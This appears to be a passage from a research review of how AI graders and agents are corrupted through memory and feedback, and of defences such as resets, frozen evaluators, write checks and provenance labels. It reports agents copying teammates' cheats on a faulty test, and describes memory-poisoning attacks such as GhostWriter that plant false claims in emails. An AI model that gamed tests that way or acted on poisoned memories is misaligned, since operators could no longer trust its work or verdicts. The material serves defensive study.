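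The strongest evidence that a mistaken verdict changes later behaviour comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Agents received programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. Their instructions were not to write code specially to pass a test, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. In most experiments, a simple program marked each submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests, and agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

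Working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. The agents' response to the mistakes of the program that accepted the cheats changed, while the program itself did not. In the feedback model, g represents that response. The response also levelled off quickly. In another experiment, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%, and three raised it to 100%.

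A better evaluator reduced the copying but didn't stop it. When an AI reviewer replaced the program, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. The rejected code showed them a method that worked on the faulty test. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

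Cheating carried over to new problems mainly within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem's record, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record was also empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked as accepted. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

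## What resets, frozen versions, write checks and provenance achieve

An operator who distrusts a grader's notes can delete them before every essay. This removes all carry-over, so the first premise no longer holds. The other remedies keep some state and offer weaker guarantees.

### Resets and unlimited retries

A reset has to cover everything that persists. Opening a new context window achieves little if the grader then loads the same notes file, or if the operator retrains the model on its past verdicts. A reset also restores any mistakes in m₀, such as a wrong label on an approved example. The main drawback is losing the accuracy that memory can add, which was 16 points for the weaker of the two models in *AGrail*.

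Operators can also reset a grader's memory at intervals. If they clear its notes every 20 essays, a false note can affect at most the next 19. In the feedback model described earlier, a reset every five episodes would prevent most of the growth that a strong response causes over 20 episodes.

However, resets let an attacker start over as often as it likes. If each attempt has a 2% chance of hitting some flaw in the evaluator, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 87%. An evaluator with a record of the first 40 attempts might recognise the 41st, but a stateless one treats it as new.

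The 87% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. If the evaluator handles a certain trick well, a hundred versions of it may all fail. Retries are most useful on borderline cases, where even the same text gets different verdicts. An attacker who learns from each rejection could do better than 87%.

An ordinary program can limit retries by counting submissions, so the evaluator doesn't need to remember anything. Stopping after five submissions reduces the attacker's chance of success to about 10%. The count is a kind of state, but it contains no text for the evaluator to read, and an attacker can change it only by submitting again. The limit fails if the attacker can open new accounts. It also can't be used in training, where a model has to submit thousands of answers to the same grader.

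Misuse spread over many sessions is harder to catch. Suppose a company requires approval for any payment above $500, and its payment agent sends $400 to the same unfamiliar account on ten different days. A monitor that starts fresh each day sees only one permitted payment at a time. It needs records of the earlier payments to detect that $4,000 has gone to one account. Those records could consist only of amounts, dates and account numbers from the bank's software, so that the agent couldn't add a false explanation.

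Plain records work less well when the pattern is in the meaning of the text, such as when someone splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions. A monitor has to read the earlier questions or a summary of them to detect this, which puts the text it is checking back into its context.

### Evaluators that change only between epochs

An operator can also let an evaluator learn but apply what it has learned only at set times. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, do this in a system that searches for better AI agents. Each candidate is a folder of code with agents that do a task, evaluators that score such work, and a meta-agent that edits the code to make new candidates. The search runs in periods called *epochs*:

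1. The system freezes one evaluator, which scores all the agents' work until the epoch ends.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces new evaluators and tests them on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with known labels.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator takes over only if it beats the current one on the anchor. The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's score, much like the reliability threshold in *LiSA*.
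4. If the evaluator changes, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. It rescores old work only when the search returns to it.

Iacob and colleagues prove that, within an epoch, each agent has a fixed chance of success on each task. Scores from the same epoch are therefore comparable, and existing guarantees for this kind of search apply. The proof assumes that the evaluator, the agents' code, the way the system produces cases and the scoring rule stay the same throughout the epoch, and that earlier outcomes don't affect later ones. An evaluator that took notes during the epoch would break these assumptions, so the result depends on there being no carry-over and doesn't provide a way to remove it. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a provider's update to the underlying model could also break the assumptions.

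The proof doesn't show that the frozen evaluator is any good. In a search for better coding agents, the system changed its code reviewer 11 times. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the benchmark's tests. The last one accepted only 21% of failing patches, but it also accepted only 35% of those that passed. On patches that both it and an earlier reviewer had judged, its average accuracy across passing and failing patches was 64%, compared with 52% for the earlier reviewers and 50% for guessing.

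Corruption could still enter when the evaluator changes. The anchor is the main protection, since the agents can't add to it. But it tests only what it contains, and Iacob and colleagues warn that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift. Ding and colleagues' rewritten rubrics show how misleading such a test can be. An edit intended to help the agents can also alter the evaluator, because the agents and the evaluator share code. In the coding search, 83% of the accepted code changes affected shared parts or both roles.

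The comparison on the anchor also has a margin of error. If each evaluator's estimated score is within η of its true score, a replacement can be up to 2η worse than the evaluator it replaces. With an error of up to 3 points, a single replacement could lower the true score by up to 6 points.

One version of the system deliberately includes the agents' work in the test. When it replaces a reviewer of scientific papers, it puts the AI-written papers that the old reviewer accepted into a pool, and later reviewers earn points for rejecting them. The pool counts for a quarter of a reviewer's score. A reviewer from an ordinary search had accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. The reviewer selected with the pool accepted both at about the same rate and was 80% accurate on the labelled papers. However, the method assumes that every paper in the pool deserved rejection,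 so if the old reviewer was right to accept one, later reviewers earn points for wrongly rejecting it.

An operator could handle a grader's notes in a similar way. The grader would mark this week's essays with last week's notes and write its new observations in a separate file. It could use them later only if they improved its marking of a fixed set of essays. That would make the third premise harder to satisfy, because a false note would have to pass a test before any later episode could read it. But useful corrections would also be delayed, and a false note that passed would affect at least a week of marking.

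### Checking records before storing them

Write checks act on the second premise, that the evaluated material can write to the evaluator's state. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to the attack of the same name, tests such checks on ten models with 1,227 poisoning cases. It covers three kinds of attack:

- A direct attack stores one record that is harmful on its face, such as a false address for a company's server.
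- A split attack stores several records that each look reasonable but do harm together.
- A dormant attack stores a record that matters only in a certain situation, such as an instruction to copy an outsider in on the month-end financial report.

The table shows the percentage of tests in which the agent responded as the attacker intended, averaged over the models. The last column shows accuracy on the same tasks without poisoned memories. The combined defence includes write checks, a filter for unusual records, and retrieval that favours reliable sources.

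| Defence | All attacks | Direct | Split | Dormant | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 94.4 |
| Consistency check before writing | 20.1 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 93.7 |
| Model judges each record before writing | 17.8 | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 93.8 |
| Retrieval favours reliable sources | 52.4 | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| Combined defence | 10.7 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 93.8 |

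The consistency check reduced direct attacks by 89%, dormant ones by 64% and split ones by 56%. The model-based check reduced direct attacks by 73%, dormant ones by 75% and split ones by 57%. Gao and colleagues conclude that write checks work much better against direct attacks than against the other two kinds, but the model-based check worked about as well against dormant attacks as against direct ones.

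Split attacks are hard to stop because the write check judges one record at a time. Suppose the essay grader proposes three notes after three essays: that students may use figures from class handouts, that the handouts include national statistics, and that handouts don't need a reference. Each is plausible, but together they would let an essay full of unsourced national figures pass. The write check is a stateless evaluator here, so it has the same weakness as the monitor that approved ten separate payments. Showing it the existing notes might help it notice the combination, but would also expose it to any false notes already in the file.

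The checks lowered accuracy by less than one point in this benchmark. They can do far more harm, as in the health-records experiments, where one model's trust scores blocked every record, including the harmless ones. The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't show how the checks would perform against an attacker who had adapted to them.

People may not do much better than models at spotting a false record by reading it. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, made attacks by changing up to three details of a genuine record. For example, a customer-service note might say that refunds above $500 need a supervisor's approval, while the altered version might say that a certain account already has approval. Reviewers recruited online, at least three per record, decided whether the agent should keep each of 240 altered and 240 genuine records,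 without being told which were which. They kept 80.4% of the altered records and 88.7% of the genuine ones.

That difference is too small to be much use in practice. If 1 record in 100 were an attack, reviewers with these rates would throw out about 57 genuine records for every attack they stopped. The actual reviewers never saw the original and altered versions side by side, and experts with access to the company's files would probably do better. An operator can compare a grader's notes with the rubric, which should catch direct contradictions. But notes are most useful in cases the rubric doesn't cover, where this comparison doesn't help.

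Re-deciding stored cases when the system retrieves them, as in the refund experiments, is a later version of the same check.

### Source labels and limits on stored text

A provenance record can help when the content of a note looks fine. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested an attack called GhostWriter on office assistants that read emails and calendar invitations. GhostWriter hides a false claim, such as a colleague's new email address, in an ordinary-looking message. The assistant stores the claim and later sends mail to the attacker. Across five memory designs and four models, the assistants stored about 98% of the false claims and acted on them about 60% of the time.

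Filters for prompt injection were a poor defence. One based on GPT-5.4-mini detected 85% of attacks written as commands but only 6% of those written as polite requests or statements of fact. Another detected none of either kind.

The researchers' own defence, AM-Sentry, has a policy for writing to memory and an optional screen for what comes out. The policy has three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a model rates each record from 0 to 1 on its usefulness u, reliability r and origin o, and on how much its type t could influence behaviour. A formula then combines the ratings:

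U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o)

The system stores the record if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. The origin rating is 1 for the user, 0.5 for a client's email and 0.2 for an untrusted email. The type rating is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact.

An instruction in an untrusted email has V = 0.8, so the policy rejects it, but a workflow from the same sender has V = 0.56 and can get through. A false fact has V = 0 whoever sent it, and V can't exceed 0.1 for a false email address, the attack in the paper's example. If the model rates such a record as essential, U is at least 0.6 even when the record's reliability is 0. The formula can therefore block instructions from untrusted senders, but it can't reliably block false information from them. In the tests, this level still let through at least 70% of the false claims with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini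 2.5 Flash.

The strictest level uses a seven-item checklist, which covers whether the record could change the agent's behaviour, contradicts other records or resists verification. A second model then checks for signs that the record has manipulated the first. This policy admitted an average of 15% of the false claims with the three larger models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which struggled with the detailed format.

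The retrieval screen removes memories that contain instructions from untrusted sources, make unverifiable claims, contradict trusted information or are irrelevant to the current request. When the screen was combined with the strictest policy, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on the three larger models, and 20% succeeded on Llama.

Torres and colleagues measured how much less useful the assistant became on tasks from a simulated working week. In the memory design they report in most detail, with most models, the screen or the strictest policy lowered the match between the assistant's answers and reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a good trade if it holds up, but the attackers did not know about the defence, and the researchers chose the weights in the formulas by intuition.

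With GPT-4o, Zou and colleagues found a larger drop in performance on ordinary tasks, about 6 points, when they combined provenance checks, confirmation of new records and an audit that traces harm back to particular memories. They measured harm as the increase in the share of a task's requirements that the agent failed to meet. The combined defence reduced this harm from 48 percentage points to 21, whereas an input filter alone reduced it only to 44.

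Source labels would be less useful to an evaluator. An office assistant can trust its user more than a stranger's email, but most of what a judge learns from a case comes from the party it is judging. *Information-flow control*, a long-established approach in computer security, makes the difficulty clear. It attaches a label to each piece of data and passes the label on to anything derived from it. In a simple version for memory,

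trust(new record) = the lowest trust of anything in the context when the model wrote it

Under this rule, every tip written by the judge that rewrites its own instructions would count as untrusted. If the operator then stopped untrusted records from affecting verdicts, the judge would lose everything it had learned from cases. This would have much the same effect as a reset, except that the judge could keep corrections people had entered directly.

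A less drastic rule would let an untrusted record send a case to a person but not change a mark. An operator could also label each note with the author whose work prompted it, and never use the note on that author's later cases. Authors could no longer benefit from notes they had caused, which would weaken the fifth premise. They could still cause notes that harmed their rivals. In training, this labelling rule would exclude nearly every note, because one model writes all the answers. None of the experiments covered here tests these rules on a judge.

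Provenance also helps the operator clean up after a false note. If the system records which old notes were in the context when the grader wrote a new one, the operator can delete the false note along with everything that might have come from it. The Red Queen Gödel Machine does this with scores, each of which carries a list of the evaluators that affected it. But if a grader reads its whole notes file every time, every later note might have come from the false one, so the operator would have to restore a copy from before the false note appeared.

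### Running the agent with and without a memory

Instead of judging a memory by its wording or source, an operator can test what it does. This bears on the fourth premise, that what the evaluator reads back moves its verdicts. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, applied this idea to agents that use tools. They took an agent that had just retrieved several memories and ran it twice from the same point. In one run, they replaced a single memory with a neutralised version, from which a language model had removed any suspicious instruction or association while keeping the harmless content. They then recorded whether neutralising the memory

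- changed the agent's next action;
- stopped an attack that had otherwise succeeded;
- prevented a breach of the rules; or
- let the agent complete a task that it had otherwise failed.

They repeated each comparison three times and took the majority result for each of the four effects. For the last three effects, a result counted as evidence of poisoning only if neutralising the memory led to an improvement.

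Running this test during normal use would be slow, because the agent has to redo its task for every memory it retrieved. So the researchers used the results to train a 7-billion-parameter model that predicts the four effects before the agent acts. If any predicted risk exceeds a threshold, a larger model rewrites the memory. In their measurements, testing every memory directly took about 20 times as long.

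The table compares DriftGuard with a model that simply inspects each memory and with A-MemGuard, an earlier defence that looks for disagreement among the retrieved memories. It shows the percentage of sleeper attacks that succeeded on three benchmarks, and the time and tokens that each defence added per task in a separate test.

| Defence | Mem2ActBench | STATE-Bench | DBBench | Added seconds | Added tokens |
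|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 23.4 | 35.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Model inspects memories | 13.9 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 3,127 |
| A-MemGuard | 11.7 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 6.2 | 2,603 |
| DriftGuard | 3.3 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 986 |

DriftGuard also raised the share of tasks that agents completed under this attack, from 11.5% to 56.1% on Mem2ActBench. Its predictions were less impressive. In separate tests with agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, it caught 55% to 73% of harmful memories when allowed to flag 10% of harmless ones. The defence tests used low thresholds, at predicted risks of 3% to 9%, so DriftGuard probably rewrote many harmless memories too. That may do little damage if the rewriting preserves their useful content.

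Torres and colleagues point out that A-MemGuard doesn't suit a memory of plain facts, because it compares the reasoning that different memories lead to. It might suit a judge's store of precedents better. But agreement is a weak test if several of the retrieved cases are false. If a random quarter of the store is wrong and the judge retrieves three cases, at least two of them will be false about 16% of the time. An attacker who targets the cases the search ranks highest could make this much more common.

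Changing one memory at a time can also miss harmful memories that duplicate each other, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. If two notes both contain an instruction to accept unsourced figures, removing either one doesn't change the grader's behavior, so both look harmless. *MemoryDojo* showed that poisoned memories tend to produce such copies. If an attack is split across several memories and needs all of them, removing any one stops it, so this test can catch split attacks that a write check misses.

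### A known-answer test for a judge

The comparison requires repeating an episode, which takes one more call for a judge that only reads and scores text but may take a long series of actions for an agent. An operator can therefore run the comparison on such a judge instead of training a model to predict the result.

The test needs a fixed set of N items with known answers, such as essays that several teachers have marked. For pass-or-fail verdicts, let eᵢ(m) be the share of runs in which the judge gets item i wrong when its state is m. The average change in error is

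D = (1/N) Σ [eᵢ(mₜ) − eᵢ(m₀)]

A positive D means the accumulated memory does more harm than good on these items, and a negative D means it helps. This applies the earlier definition of corruption to a whole set of items. The anchor test in the Red Queen Gödel Machine is similar, but it compares different evaluators rather than the same evaluator with and without its memory.

The operator should run the test on a copy of the judge's state and then delete the copy, so that the test items never enter the judge's memory. The items should include many borderline cases, because verdicts on those change most. With 200 items and five runs of each, a test takes 1,000 verdicts with the accumulated state and another 1,000 with the starting state. The operator can reuse the starting-state verdicts in later tests as long as the model and its instructions don't change.

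Looking only at the average could miss a serious problem. If the judge is evenly split on every item, with 200 items and five runs in each condition, chance alone could move D by about four percentage points in either direction. A false note that reversed the judge's verdicts on four essays would raise D by only two points. But if each of those essays went from five correct verdicts to five wrong ones, the problem would be obvious in the individual results.

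An operator also learns more from measuring the errors than from checking whether a false record got into memory. Zou and colleagues tested different ways for an attacker to choose from the same set of altered records. Random choice gave the attack a 58% success rate and an average harm of 0.68. Choosing the records most likely to make a task fail raised the success rate to 75%, but the average harm only to 0.70. Choosing the most harmful records gave a success rate of 71% and an average harm of 0.78.

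The test can't detect a note that doesn't apply to any of its items. For example, it would miss a dormant note about translated sources if none of its essays used them. Ding and colleagues' rubrics would also pass if the test items came from the benchmark instead of the judge's real work. The operator should keep adding recent cases that people have marked, and hide the items from anyone whose work the judge evaluates. Regrading a random sample of everyday cases with an empty memory would give wider coverage. When the new verdict differs from the original, a person still has to decide which is right.

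If the test reveals a problem, the operator can look for the cause by removing half the notes and testing again. With one bad note among 400, nine rounds are enough to find it. If copies of the bad note make the search fail, the operator can return to the last saved state that passed the test and regrade the cases judged since.
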